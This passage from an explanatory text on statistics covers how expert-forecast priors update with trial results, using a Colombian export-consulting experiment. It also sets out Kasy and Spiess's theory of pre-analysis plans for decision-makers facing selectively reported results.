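The two effects are perfectly correlated in this matrix, and the variance of the difference between them is 6 + 6 − 2 × 6 = 0. An analyst who used it as the prior would be certain that the subsidy adds exactly 3 points, just because the economists agree on that number. The conditional questions gave a correlation of 0.8 and standard deviations of 4 and 5, which makes the covariance 16. The mixture formula carries over, so the analyst adds the two matrices:

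$$\begin{pmatrix}16&16\\16&25\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}6&6\\6&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}22&22\\22&31\end{pmatrix}.$$

With this prior, the disappointing result for training alone lowers the mean for the subsidised version from 8 to 5.87 points. Using the disagreement matrix alone would lower it only to 6.8.

Small panels make the problem worse. Three experts' forecasts can vary in at most two independent directions. If the trial has five arms, a prior that uses their covariance matrix therefore has zero variance for at least three independent combinations of the effects, as if those were known exactly. A large panel avoids this, but its correlations still reflect the experts' temperaments.

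Past forecast errors can help show how errors are correlated across arms. In DellaVigna and Pope's button-pressing experiment, the average forecasts were too low by 153 to 181 points in all three arms with a target of 2,000 points, and by 71 and 75 points in the two arms with delayed payment. They were too high by 17 to 89 points in the three arms that relied on comparison with others or on the task's importance. Arms that work through the same mechanism seem to have similar errors. An analyst with too little data to estimate every covariance could therefore model each arm's forecast error as the sum of an error common to all arms, an error common to similar arms, and an error specific to that arm.

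Even many past results may not be enough to determine the correlations. Zhiheng You used data from 79 schools in Project STAR, a trial of small classes in Tennessee, to estimate how the effects for different groups of pupils were related. Only six schools had usable estimates for all four groups. The correlation between the effects for two disadvantaged groups was 0.79 when the prior had to be normal and 0.31 when it could take any shape. For the ministry's two arms, with standard deviations of 4 and 5, the subsidised version's mean after the trial would be 6.1 points with the higher correlation and 7.3 with the lower one. If that version needed 7 points to cover its cost, the ministry would adopt it only if it used the lower correlation.

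## Updating the prior with a small trial: the Colombian export programme

The labour ministry example is invented, but Iacovone and colleagues took the same steps with the Colombian export programme. The academics, policymakers and firms they asked had all expected exports to rise. The trial found no rise in 2019 and some evidence of a fall in 2020. The experts should have changed their minds more about some outcomes than others, because the trial measured some effects far more precisely. The 2023 working paper gives the detailed numbers, and their 2025 *Econometrica* article reports the same pattern.

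### The programme and the trial

Commodities such as oil, coal and coffee make up more than 80% of Colombia's merchandise exports. A government agency designed a programme to improve firms' management so that a wider range of them would export. In April 2018 the researchers divided the 200 eligible applicants by lottery into two groups of 100. Consultants spent about 12 hours assessing each firm in both groups. The agency then offered each firm in the treatment group 190 more hours of help, with 30 on commercial strategy and 160 on two other areas the firm chose, such as production methods or quality standards. This help was worth about $13,800 per firm, of which each firm paid between $1,000 and $2,100.

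The results came from customs records, which list each firm's exports by product and destination. The records covered all 200 firms, so the trial lost no participants. The trial's weakness was its small sample of very different firms. They had between 2 and 750 employees, and only about half had exported in the year before they applied. In 2019, 94 of them exported nothing, the median firm exported $5,029 and the average was $396,000.

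### Three panels of experts

Between June and October 2018 the researchers questioned seven Colombian policymakers, from the vice minister of commerce to the programme's coordinator. They also questioned eleven academics who had published on management or on Colombian firms, and the managers of ten firms in the treatment group. Some firms began their consulting during those months, but it was too early for anyone to have seen an effect on exports. For each outcome, each expert spread 20 stones over a grid of bins, as with GSK's chips.

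The experts forecast the effect of offering the help, including to firms that would turn it down. In the example in the instructions, 100 firms receive an offer. Ten decline, 10 accept but gain nothing, 40 increase their exports by 10% and 40 increase them by 50%. Average export growth across all 100 firms is 24%, so if the control group's exports grow by 5%, the effect is 19 percentage points. Asking only about participating firms would have been a problem because experts who expected different take-up would have had different sets of firms in mind.

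The researchers did not pay for accurate forecasts, because the results were years away. They asked managers about the average firm instead of their own, which gave them less reason to exaggerate.

The experts also forecast what share of firms would accept the offer. The median forecasts were 58% for managers, 63% for academics and 73% for policymakers, but 83% of firms actually received consulting. The experts' optimism about exports therefore did not come from overestimating participation. The policymakers' median forecast was a 13-point rise in the share of firms that export, which at 73% take-up implies about 18 points per participating firm. Learning that take-up was 83% should have raised their forecast to about 15 points.

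To form a prior for each panel, the researchers added up its stones in each bin, which is linear pooling with equal weights. They then fitted a smooth curve, either a bell curve with one tail longer than the other or a mixture of up to five normal distributions, and checked that the curve's quantiles were close to those of the stones. Fitting involves choices that could affect the result. Iacovone, McKenzie and Meager added the charts to the trial's public registration, *Export Facilitation through Improving Management* (2018), in October 2018 and the fitted curves in August 2019, both before collecting follow-up data.

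The researchers also used two other priors for comparison. For the prior based on past research, they assumed that the programme would raise the share of export-related management practices that firms used by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3. They then multiplied this assumed increase by the relationship between those practices and exports across firms before the trial. The default prior was a very wide normal distribution centred on zero.

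### The statistical model

The conventional analysis was a regression. Write $Y_i$ for firm $i$'s outcome in a given year after the programme began, $T_i$ for whether the firm received the offer (1 or 0) and $\tau$ for the treatment effect. Then

$$Y_i=\alpha+\tau T_i+\sum_{s=1}^{5}\lambda_sY_{i,-s}+\sum_{j=1}^{54}\delta_jG_{ij}+\varepsilon_i.$$

The first sum adjusts for the firm's outcome in each of the five years before the programme. The second adjusts for the firm's group in the lottery. The researchers had sorted similar firms into 54 groups, mostly of four, and drawn two firms from each group of four for treatment. $G_{ij}$ is 1 if firm $i$ belongs to group $j$ and 0 otherwise.

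The Bayesian analysis used the same equation and assumed normal errors. With normal errors and no prior information, the most likely coefficients are those from ordinary regression, so the two analyses are easy to compare. Only $\tau$ had an informative prior from the experts. The intercept and the coefficients on past outcomes had weak priors, so the data determined them.

The 54 group terms needed different treatment because an average over four firms is very noisy, and in a Bayesian model uncertainty about all these terms can make the treatment effect more uncertain. The researchers therefore assumed that the terms came from a common normal distribution, which shrinks each one towards their shared mean. The weights are calculated in the same way as when combining a forecast with an estimate. If the terms have variance $v$ and the firms' errors have variance $s^2$, the estimate for a group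 of four keeps a share $v/(v+s^2/4)$ of its deviation from the mean. When the firms' errors have twice the standard deviation of the group terms, that share is one half. The researchers did not shrink the adjustments for firm size, export history and the other characteristics used to sort the firms.

The experts' priors were not normal, so the posterior had no simple formula. A computer drew many values from it, and the share of draws in any range estimates the probability of that range. With the default prior, the results were very close to the conventional ones, so the differences under the other priors come from the experts and not from the shrinkage.

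### Three outcomes

The table gives each panel's median forecast and the conventional estimates, with standard errors in brackets. "Varieties" are distinct combinations of product and destination, so a firm that sells perfume to Ecuador and leather goods to Chile has two. The value of exports is on a transformed scale, where 0.12 means roughly a 12% increase for a firm that already exports.

| Outcome | Policymakers | Academics | Firms | Estimate for 2019 | Estimate for 2020 |
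|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms exporting (points) | 13 | 6 | 10 | −0.5 (4.3) | −6.5 (4.2) |
| Export varieties per firm | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | −0.03 (0.96) | −1.69 (0.76) |
| Value of exports | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.38 (0.49) | −0.90 (0.51) |

#### Whether a firm exports

In 2019, 54% of control firms exported. The 95% interval for the treatment effect ran from −9 to 8 points, and the posteriors from all three panels nearly matched it. A policymaker who had expected a gain of 13 points should have almost entirely abandoned that forecast.

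This happened because the experts were unsure and the trial was fairly precise. A normal prior has less than a tenth of the weight only if its standard deviation is more than three times the trial's standard error, which here means more than about 13 points. A prior of any shape also has little influence where its curve is nearly flat, because it gives neighbouring values almost the same probability. The prior from past research was narrower, and its posterior moved a long way towards the trial's estimate without reaching it.

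#### Export variety

Control firms averaged 10.1 varieties in 2019. Here the priors made the result more precise.

| Source | 95% prior interval | 95% interval after the trial | Width after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial alone | none | −1.9 to 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Firms' prior | −1 to 9.6 | −0.8 to 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Policymakers' prior | 0.5 to 5 | −0.03 to 2.1 | 2.1 |

Narrowing an interval from 3.8 to 2.1 would normally take about 3.3 times as many firms. The opinions of seven policymakers therefore narrowed the interval as much as adding about 450 firms would have, more than twice the number in the trial.

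The managers' prior was almost three times as wide as the trial's interval, but it still narrowed that interval a lot because it was lopsided. Its median was 1.5, with a lower limit only 2.5 below that and an upper limit 8.1 above. The managers thought a large fall in variety very unlikely, and the trial ruled out a large rise, so combining the two left a narrow range. A normal prior of the same width would have reduced the interval only to about 3.5.

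Iacovone and colleagues present this as a case where the prior and the data agree. The agreement is loose, since the policymakers' interval excludes both zero and the trial's estimate, though the estimate is noisy enough to be compatible with their median (p = 0.11). The narrower posterior interval is not evidence of agreement, because with a normal prior its width depends only on the variances of the prior and the estimate, not on how far apart they are. The 2020 estimate of −1.69 did conflict with the policymakers' prior, and their posterior moved only part of the way towards it.

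The researchers also gained precision without using any opinions, by dropping the 19 firms with exceptionally high exports before the programme. The standard error for 2019 fell from 0.96 to 0.55, which gives an interval about 2.2 wide, almost as narrow as the one from the policymakers' prior. The estimate then applies only to the other 181 firms, but these probably matter more to a government trying to broaden its export base.

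#### The value of exports

The trial's 95% interval for the value of exports in 2019 ran from −1.33 to 0.58, and the policymakers' posterior was almost the same as their prior. The published probabilities suggest that their prior had a standard deviation of around 0.07, compared with a standard error of 0.49 for the trial. If the prior were normal, the trial would get about 2% of the weight and lower the mean from 0.12 to 0.11. The trial would have needed roughly 48 times as many firms, or nearly 10,000, for its estimate to carry as much weight as the policymakers' prior.

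The estimate is so noisy partly because of the scale used to measure exports. Exports vary enormously between firms, so the researchers used the inverse hyperbolic sine, $\ln(x+\sqrt{x^2+1})$, which behaves like a logarithm for large values but also works at zero. A firm that exports nothing scores 0, a firm that exports $5,029 scores 9.2, and doubling those exports adds only 0.7. If one of the 100 treated firms goes from exporting $5,029 to exporting nothing, the group's average falls by 0.09, which is three-quarters of the gain the policymakers expected from the whole programme.

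The unit matters too. If exports were measured in thousands of dollars, the same firm would score 2.3 instead of 9.2, and starting or stopping exports would count for much less relative to growth. The experts' instructions explained effects as percentage growth, which does not change with the unit. The prior and the estimate therefore measure somewhat different things, but the formula for combining them assumes they measure the same thing. Two of the researchers have since dropped this transformation. *Group Consulting Continues to Benefit Firms after a Decade* (Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney, 2026) uses ordinary logarithms for surviving firms and untransformed values instead.

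A better model would treat starting to export and exporting more as separate effects. Iacovone and colleagues planned to use models suited to each type of outcome, but could not convert the experts' answers into priors for those models. A forecast of a 12% rise could mean that new firms start exporting, that existing exporters grow, or both, and the charts did not record which. The researchers suggest asking experts how likely each explanation is. The labour ministry would need to ask the same question about earnings, since people without jobs earn nothing.

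### The probability of passing a threshold

The researchers also asked the policymakers for the smallest effect that would make the programme worth expanding. The posterior probability of passing this threshold is the share of the computer's draws above it. The results under the default prior imply thresholds of roughly 10 percentage points for the share of firms exporting, one additional variety, and 4% for the value of exports.

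The next table compares these probabilities with the p-values from a standard test of zero effect. All columns are for 2019 except the last.

| Outcome | p-value | Default prior | Academics | Firms | Policymakers | Policymakers, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms exporting | 0.90 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Export varieties | 0.98 | 12% | 18% | 19% | 30% | 5% |
| Value of exports | 0.44 | 20% | 68% | 69% | 87% | 85% |

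None of the estimates for the three outcomes in 2019 differs significantly from zero, yet they have different implications for a policymaker deciding whether to expand the programme. The trial nearly rules out a worthwhile effect on the share of firms exporting, but it leaves the policymaker almost as confident as before about the effect on the value of exports.

Estimating the probability that the effect is large enough to be worth paying for requires a prior. A p-value does not give this probability. IDinsight, which advises governments and charities on evidence, recommends such probabilities partly because decision-makers find them easier to understand.

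The rule's usefulness depends on its threshold. The policymakers who set the thresholds also supplied one of the priors, so an official who wanted the programme to continue could have influenced the result by setting a low threshold or forecasting a large effect. For the value of exports, the 4% threshold was well below the policymakers' median forecast of 12%. On their prior, the programme had close to a 90% chance of passing before the trial had produced any results. The threshold was also less than a tenth of the trial's standard error, so the trial could not distinguish an effect just above it from one just below.

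The choice of outcome also affects the decision. The minister in Fischer and Stein's example, who wanted more than a 70% chance of success, would not expand the programme based on the first two outcomes but would expand it based on export value, at least with the policymakers' prior. Iacovone and colleagues give more weight to the outcomes that the trial measured well, and conclude that the programme is very unlikely to be worth expanding.

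That is reasonable, but it does not follow from their calculations, which treat each outcome separately. Someone who learns that the programme did not lead more firms to export should also lower their forecast of its effect on export value. Suppose the policymakers' prior for the share of firms exporting has a standard deviation of 13 points and a correlation of 0.8 with their prior for export value. The trial lowers the first forecast by about 12 points. The forecast for value then falls by 12 × 0.8 × 0.07/13, or about 0.05, to 0.07, and its standard deviation falls from 0.07 to 0.046. The chance of passing the threshold drops from 87% to about 73%. The disappointing results for other outcomes, such as the number of destinations, would lower that chance further. To estimate the correlations, the researchers would have needed to ask a few more questions, like the conditional questions for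 the ministry's two training arms.

### Effects on individual firms

An average effect near zero could hide large gains at some firms and losses at others. A government might then keep the programme and choose firms more carefully. The spread of individual effects depends on the correlation $\rho$ between how a firm would do with the programme and how the same firm would do without it. If both outcomes have variance $s^2$ after adjusting for the firm's characteristics,

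$$\text{variance of individual effects}=2(1-\rho)s^2.$$

If the correlation is 1, the programme affects every firm equally, and if it is 0.5, its effects vary from firm to firm as much as the outcomes do.

No trial can measure this correlation, because nobody can observe the same firm both with and without the programme. The researchers therefore also asked academics and policymakers for priors on it. Both groups thought that firms doing well without the programme would mostly do well with it. Combining these priors with the data on overall export performance gave effects close to zero for most firms, with some probably gaining and others probably losing. The estimated gains and losses are roughly symmetrical, but that may be because the model uses a normal distribution. Even with a larger sample, these estimates would still depend on what the experts believed about the correlation.

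### When the trial cannot correct the experts

A sceptic could object that the 87% for export value mostly reflects the policymakers' optimism and owes little to the trial. Arcand (2013) describes how he evaluated a donor's programme and urged the donor to cancel it, but the donor kept it going. His model has an evaluator who relies on conventional tests, a policymaker who started the programme because of her priors, and a decision-maker who combines those priors with the results. He shows that the programme is very likely to continue even when the evaluator recommends cancelling it, because the priors that justified starting it also help to justify continuing it.

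McKenzie replies in the World Bank's *Bringing informative priors into your experiment* that a posterior close to the prior is a useful finding, because it shows that the trial was uninformative about that outcome. People should then roughly keep whatever beliefs they started with. On this view the 87% is not evidence for the programme, which readers can see by comparing the posterior with the prior. Iacovone and colleagues add that their results are similar for all the informative priors, so the results don't depend on any one person's opinion.

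The reply is right that a conventional analysis of export value would have reported an insignificant negative effect, which officials could easily have misread as evidence that the programme failed. But a minister who sees only the final probability cannot tell whether it came from the trial or the experts. The prior and the default result need to appear next to it, so that the minister can see a gap as large as the one between 87% and 20% for export value and treat the final probability with caution.

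The similarity between the panels' forecasts for export value is less reassuring. The three probabilities were between 68% and 87%, but all three panels could have been too optimistic for the same reasons. Results for the other outcomes suggest that they were. The policymakers' median forecast for an overall index of export performance was a gain of 0.28 standard deviations, and the academics' was 0.13. The estimate for 2019 was −0.01, with a standard error of 0.06. Experts who overestimated the effects that the trial could measure probably overestimated the effect on export value too, so keeping their original forecast for it ignores relevant evidence.

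The vague prior that Finan and Pouzo recommend as a safeguard would not help much here. Once the trial's noise is included, the estimate for export value in 2019 was only about one standard deviation below what the policymakers' prior predicted. A correction has to come from other outcomes or from the panel's earlier forecasts.

The experts may also have been forecasting a different programme from the one firms received. The original plan focused on exports, but the agency's priorities moved towards general productivity during the consulting. A follow-up survey of 172 firms found that the offer raised the use of general management practices by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on export practices. Some consultants advised firms to concentrate on the domestic market. This particularly undermines the prior from past research, which assumed a 10-point improvement in export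 practices. Nobody forecasting in 2018 could have allowed for the pandemic in 2020 either. The forecasts might have been lower if the researchers had told the experts what the consultants were doing and asked them again before anyone saw the export data.

Iacovone and colleagues suggest that future trials could use their posteriors as priors. The posterior for the share of firms exporting mostly reflects evidence, but the one for export value mostly reflects the experts' opinions from 2018. An analyst who combined the latter with the forecasts of a new panel with similar views would count those opinions twice. It would be safer to pass on the trial's estimates and standard errors and let each new analyst choose a prior. The estimates should also come with a description of the programme, since a different design might do better. Iacovone, McKenzie and Maloney found that Colombian car-parts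 firms that had received consulting in small groups were 10 percentage points more likely to export up to a decade later. That programme gave firms 408 hours of coordinated help from a single organisation, while the export programme divided 190 hours among separate consulting companies. The replication package (2024) for the export trial includes the experts' priors and the export records, so analysts can replace the priors and repeat the calculations.

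## Testing when some results may go unreported

Customs records covered every firm in the Colombian trial, so readers knew that no firm's results were missing. Other decision-makers may not know whether they have all the results. Suppose the labour ministry pays a contractor to test its training scheme in two cities and receives results for only one. The second trial may never have taken place, or it may have gone badly and the contractor did not report it. Kasy and Spiess work out which test the ministry should use when it cannot tell which of these happened, and how it can use a prior while keeping the test valid even if the prior is optimistic.

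### A game between analyst and decision-maker

Their model has four steps. First, the decision-maker announces a rule that gives a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis for every report the analyst might make. The analyst can then send a message, such as a pre-analysis plan. Next, the analyst sees whatever results are available and chooses which to report. Finally, the decision-maker applies the rule.

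The analyst wants the null hypothesis rejected whether or not the programme works, and can withhold results but not falsify them. The decision-maker wants the most powerful test whose size is at most 5%. The analyst may know more than the decision-maker about the likely effect and about which results will be available. A decision-maker who knew which results were available could easily solve the problem by demanding all of them and refusing to reject the null if the analyst left one out.

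### Five rules for two sites

Kasy and Spiess illustrate the problem with two sites where the programme has the same true effect. Each site's estimate is normally distributed with a variance of 1, so effects are measured in standard errors. For the training scheme, where the standard error is 3 points, an effect of 2 standard errors would be a gain of 6 points. The null hypothesis is that the effect is zero or negative. The first site's estimate is available with probability 0.9 and the second's with probability 0.5, independently. Both are available 45% of the time, exactly one 50% of the time and neither 5% of the time. The analyst learns which estimates are available before seeing their values.

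The combined estimate is the sum of the $k$ estimates divided by $\sqrt{k}$, which keeps its variance at 1. A one-sided 5% test rejects when the combined estimate exceeds 1.645.

The benchmark is the full-data test, which always uses both estimates. It is the most powerful valid test, but the decision-maker cannot rely on it because a site's estimate is often missing.

The naive rule applies the same threshold to whatever the analyst reports, as if those were the only results. Suppose the estimates from two sites are 1.8 and 0.2. Combined, they give 2.0/√2 = 1.41, which is below the threshold of 1.645, but if the analyst reports only the first site, the rule rejects the null. If the programme has no effect and both sites are available, the chance that at least one estimate exceeds 1.645 is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, almost double the nominal 5%. The analyst can also report both sites when neither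 passes alone but the combination does, which raises the false rejection rate to about 11%. With ten sites, the analyst can choose from up to 1,023 selections, and Kasy and Spiess find that the naive rule rejects a true null almost half the time.

The conservative rule rejects only if the analyst reports both sites and their combined estimate exceeds 1.645. Hiding a site no longer helps, but an honest analyst who has only one site can never get a rejection. With ten sites whose availability ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, all ten are available only about 2% of the time, so a rule that requires all of them almost never rejects, however well the programme works.

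A decision-maker who receives no plan can do better by choosing in advance which results to rely on. In the example, they could ignore the second site and reject if the analyst reports an estimate from the first site above 1.645.

With a pre-analysis plan, the analyst states which sites are available before seeing the results. The decision-maker then rejects the null hypothesis if the analyst reports the results from all of those sites and their combined estimate exceeds 1.645.

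The table compares the five rules. The percentages are averages over which sites are available, and are calculated for an analyst who reports whatever is most likely to produce a rejection.

| Rule | False rejections if the effect is zero | Rejections if the effect is 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Full-data test (benchmark) | 5% | 88% |
| Naive | 7.5% | 73% |
| Conservative | 2.3% | 40% |
| First site only, no plan | 4.5% | 57% |
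| Pre-analysis plan | 4.8% | 72% |

The rule with a plan detects the effect almost as often as the naive rule, without the extra false rejections. Its false rejection rate is slightly below 5% only because 5% of the time neither site is available.

### Why reporting more must never hurt

Whatever rule the decision-maker announces, the analyst will choose the report with the highest chance of rejection. Having an extra result never lowers that chance, because the analyst can leave it out. Only the rules Kasy and Spiess call monotonic can therefore operate in practice. Under a monotonic rule, adding a result to the report never makes rejection less likely for any given data. If the decision-maker announces a different kind of rule, such as the naive one, the analyst's choices will turn it into a monotonic rule with a higher rejection rate.

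Bad results can count against the programme under such a rule, but only if the decision-maker treats a missing result at least as harshly as a bad one. Under the conservative rule, a terrible estimate from the second site and a missing one both prevent a rejection, so the analyst gains nothing by leaving that site out.

Monotonicity also makes it easier to check a test's size. A monotonic rule rejects at least as often with complete data as with partial data. So if it rejects a true null at most 5% of the time when every result is available, it also meets the 5% limit when some are missing.

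### How a plan lets the decision-maker use the analyst's knowledge

The analyst in the two-site example knows which sites are available, and the decision-maker would like to use that information. Asking for it after the results are in does not work, because an analyst with estimates of 1.8 and 0.2 would say that the second site never took part. Kasy and Spiess prove that if the analyst sends no message before seeing the data, the analyst can exploit any rule that depends on the analyst's private knowledge.

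Before the results are in, an analyst has the best chance of getting a rejection by registering a test that reflects their true expectations. If both sites are available and the true effect is 2 standard errors, registering both gives an 88% chance of rejection, compared with 64% for registering only one. If only the first site is available, an analyst who registers both will never get a rejection. Likewise, an analyst who expects the programme to work better in one city has good reason to register a test that gives that city more weight.

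The plan is useful only because the analyst and the decision-maker want different things. If they shared the same goals, the analyst could just as well send a message after seeing the data. Kasy and Spiess add that a single decision-maker whose preferences are consistent over time does not need a plan, since they have no reason to cheat themselves. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) examines when that consistency fails. Some common criteria for choosing a statistical rule before the data arrive may lead to a different decision if applied afterwards, and the paper proposes a way to check for this.

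### Any valid test, with the worst assumed about the gaps

Kasy and Spiess's main result gives the decision-maker a simple procedure. The analyst registers any test of valid size that uses the full data, including results that may never appear. Once the report arrives, the decision-maker applies that test and gives every unreported result the value least favourable to rejection. This is the worst-case rule. If $t(X)$ is the registered test's probability of rejecting with full data $X$, and the analyst reports the results in the set $I$, the decision-maker rejects with probability

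$$b(X_I,I)=\min_{X':\,X'_I=X_I} t(X'),$$

where the minimum covers every complete set of results $X'$ that matches the report.

The first of the proof's two parts shows that the procedure is valid. Reporting another result rules out some possible values for the missing results, so the minimum cannot fall. The rule is therefore monotonic, and its size is no larger than the registered test's.

Second, no other valid rule has more power. Any monotonic rule of valid size, when applied to complete data, is itself a full-data test that the analyst could have registered. For an incomplete report, monotonicity means that the original rule rejects with no higher probability than it would for any way of filling the gaps. The worst-case rule based on that test rejects with the lowest of those probabilities, so it rejects at least as often as the original rule. Once the size is fixed, the analyst and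 the decision-maker both want as much power as possible, so the decision-maker can leave the choice of test to the analyst.

The least favourable value for a missing estimate depends on the test. For a one-sided test that adds up the estimates, it is an arbitrarily large loss, so one missing site prevents a rejection. Suppose instead that the analyst registers a two-sided test on two independent estimates, each measured in standard errors, which rejects when the sum of their squares exceeds 5.99. The least favourable value is then zero, and the decision-maker can still reject if the other estimate is more than 2.45 standard errors from zero. The threshold would be 1.96 if the test used that estimate alone.

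The worst-case rule also protects the ministry if a city drops out because its results were bad. Kasy and Spiess assume that, for a given true effect, whether a result is available does not depend on the result itself. Under that assumption, the size is at most 5% for each pattern of gaps separately. Even without it, the rule rejects only if the registered test would have rejected for every possible value of the missing estimate, so averaged over all patterns it cannot reject more often than the registered test, whatever caused the gaps. The rule does not correct bias in a reported estimate caused by participants leaving the study. Correcting that bias requires bounds on the missing outcomes.

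### The analyst's problem as a linear programme

The decision-maker's procedure leaves the analyst to decide which test to register. The analyst looks for a rejection probability $b$ for every possible report. Write $K$ for the full set of results, $J$ for those that turn out to be available, $P$ for the analyst's prior over both results and availability, and $P_0$ for the distribution of the results under the null. The analyst solves

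$$\max_b \int b(X_J,J)\,dP(X,J)$$

subject to

$$\begin{aligned}
\int b(X,K)\,dP_0(X)&\le 0.05 &&\text{(size)}\\
0\le b(X_J,J)&\le 1 &&\text{(range)}\\
b(X_J,J)&\le b(X,K) &&\text{(monotonicity)}
\end{aligned}$$

with the last two holding for all possible results and all patterns of availability. The objective is the expected power. It and the constraints are linear in the unknown probabilities, so this is a linear programme, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

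Kasy and Spiess provide a tool for this, *The PAP App*, whose tutorial describes a trial in three villages. Each village's result is either significant or insignificant, and a true null produces a significant result 5% of the time. The villages' results are available with probabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Because each result can also be missing, there are 27 possible reports. Eight are complete, and the worst-case rule determines the test's decision for the other 19. The best plan is as follows.

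| Significant villages, if all three report | Probability of rejecting |
|---|---|
| First only | 94.7% |
| Any two, or all three | 100% |
| Second only, third only, or none | 0% |

If the first village's result is significant and the other two are missing, the decision-maker assumes both were insignificant and rejects with probability 94.7%. If the first result is missing, the decision-maker rejects only if the other two are both significant. The plan relies heavily on the first village because its result is the most likely to be available.

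The 94.7% requires the decision-maker to use a random draw, which few ministries would welcome. Always rejecting in that case would give a size of 5.2%, just over the limit. Kasy and Spiess show that when a test has finitely many rejection probabilities, there is a best plan with at most one strictly between 0 and 1. When estimates are normally distributed, the app divides the possible values into a grid because the programme needs a finite number of unknowns.

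### Where the prior enters

The prior $P$ appears in the objective but not in the size constraint, so a mistaken prior about the effect or about which sites will report can reduce the test's power but can't make the test invalid. The standard errors still have to be right, because the size constraint depends only on how the estimates behave under the null.

The prior can change which test is best. In the two-site example, suppose nobody knows in advance which sites will be available. One valid plan uses only the first site. Another rejects if either site's estimate exceeds 1.955, a threshold high enough to keep the size at 5% when both report. If the effect is 0.3 standard errors, the first plan rejects 8.0% of the time and the second 6.8%. If the effect is 2 standard errors, the rates are 57% and 60%. Kasy and Spiess confirm that using only the first site is optimal for a decision-maker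 certain that the effect is 0.3 standard errors.

Expert forecasts can supply this prior to the analyst who writes the plan or, if there is no plan, to the decision-maker who has to choose a test. The decision-maker cannot always tell from a plan that its prior is poor, because Kasy and Spiess show that every test that uses the full 5% without randomising is optimal under some prior.

### When the analyst knows what will be available

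The linear programme has a simpler solution if the analyst knows which results will be available. The best plan is then a likelihood-ratio test on those results. It rejects when

$$\frac{\text{probability of the results under the prior}}{\text{probability of the results under the null}}>\kappa,$$

where the analyst sets $\kappa$ so that the size is 5%. (For continuous estimates, these are probability densities.) The numerator averages over all the effects the prior allows. The test therefore rejects for the results that the experts' forecasts make much more likely than the null does.

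For one estimate $y$ with standard error $\sigma$, and a normal prior with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\gamma$, the numerator is a normal density with mean $\mu$ and variance $\gamma^2+\sigma^2$. Dividing by the null density and completing the square shows that the ratio rises with

$$\left|\,y+\frac{\mu\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}\right|.$$

Hoff (2019) derives the same test in *Smaller p-values via indirect information*. For the ministry's prior and trial, the shift is 5 × 9/16 = 2.8 points. A test of size 5% then rejects for an estimated gain above 4.9 points or a loss above 10.6. An ordinary two-sided test rejects beyond 5.9 points in either direction, so the forecasts have made a gain easier to detect and a loss much harder.

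With two cities, the test uses both estimates but weights them unequally. In the earlier example, the experts forecast gains of 5 points in the first city and 1 point in the second, and testing only the first had an expected power of just over 50%. The likelihood-ratio test adds the squares of $y_1+2.8$ and $y_2+0.6$ and rejects when the total exceeds about 76, which gives an expected power of 57%. Part of the increase in power comes from rejecting when a city shows a large loss, which would not help an analyst who needs evidence that the scheme works. That analyst should choose a one-sided null, as in Kasy and Spiess's two-site example.

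### Other tests that use a prior at a fixed size

Using a prior to choose a conventional procedure is a much older idea than pre-analysis plans. Hoff traces it to John Pratt, who in 1963 constructed a confidence interval for a normal mean with the smallest expected width under a prior. The interval covers the true value 95% of the time whether or not the prior is right, and is shorter on average if the prior is accurate.

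Hoff's test is the counterpart of Pratt's interval, since it rejects zero when the interval leaves zero out. Its p-value has a short formula. Writing $\Phi$ for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value,

$$p=1-\left|\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{y}{\sigma}+\frac{2\mu\sigma}{\gamma^2}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-\frac{y}{\sigma}\right)\right|.$$

If the true effect is zero, this p-value falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time for any prior mean and variance. For the ministry's estimated gain of 2 points, it is 0.26, compared with 0.50 from an ordinary two-sided test. Hoff proves that when the experts expected a gain, this p-value approaches half the ordinary one as the estimated gain grows. If the trial had found a loss of 6 points, the ordinary p-value would have been 0.046 and this one 0.47, so using an optimistic panel's forecasts could hide evidence of harm.

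Some experts think that a programme may do nothing at all, but the probability they give to this does not change the test. Suppose the prior gives probability $1-w$ to an effect of exactly zero and $w$ to the normal distribution. The likelihood ratio becomes $1-w$ plus $w$ times the old ratio, which ranks all possible results in the same order as before. The ministry therefore only has to ask its experts how large the effect would be if there is one.

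Hoff also shows how to get a prior without experts. If the ministry ran separate trials in many cities, it could build each city's prior from the other cities' results. When the estimates are independent, the p-value for a city remains valid even if the model linking the cities is wrong. Unlike Kasy and Spiess, Hoff does not consider an analyst who might hide some cities' results.

### Results outside the plan

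Under the worst-case rule, a result affects the decision only if the registered test uses it. In practice, researchers often report more than they planned. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 83% of experimental economists supported deviations from a plan if researchers disclosed them. In one trial of the effects of sleep, for example, the researchers had registered net savings as an outcome, but participants made large withdrawals just before the study ended, so the researchers argued that deposits were a better measure.

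Sarfati and Vilfort propose that researchers state which data would have led them to report an unplanned result, and adjust the test for that condition. Suppose a researcher reports an unplanned estimate only because it exceeds 1.645 standard errors, and the estimate is 2 standard errors. The ordinary one-sided p-value is 0.023. If the effect is zero, 5% of estimates exceed the cut-off, so the corrected p-value is 0.023/0.05, or about 0.46. If the reason for the deviation is unrelated to the data, such as an oversight in the plan, no correction is needed.

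This method lets the ministry use a late result that the worst-case rule would ignore. It mainly suits a researcher who is honest about why they reported the result, although Sarfati and Vilfort also test how sensitive the answer is to a wrong reason. The analyst Kasy and Spiess describe would give whichever reason led to the smallest correction.

### What the model leaves out

Kasy and Spiess acknowledge that their model ignores the effort of writing and explaining a complicated plan. The best test may have an oddly shaped rejection region that is hard to describe in words, so they also consider simple plans, which name a set of results and one threshold. The model also leaves out the burden of communicating findings, which was central to an earlier version of their work, *Rationalizing Pre-Analysis Plans* (Kasy and Spiess, 2022). In that version, the analyst's payoff fell with every result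 reported. If a favourable decision is worth 1 to the analyst and each reported result subtracts 0.1, the analyst will never report more than ten. Plans helped when reporting was burdensome and the analyst had many results to choose from, but the decision-maker could sometimes do better without a plan.

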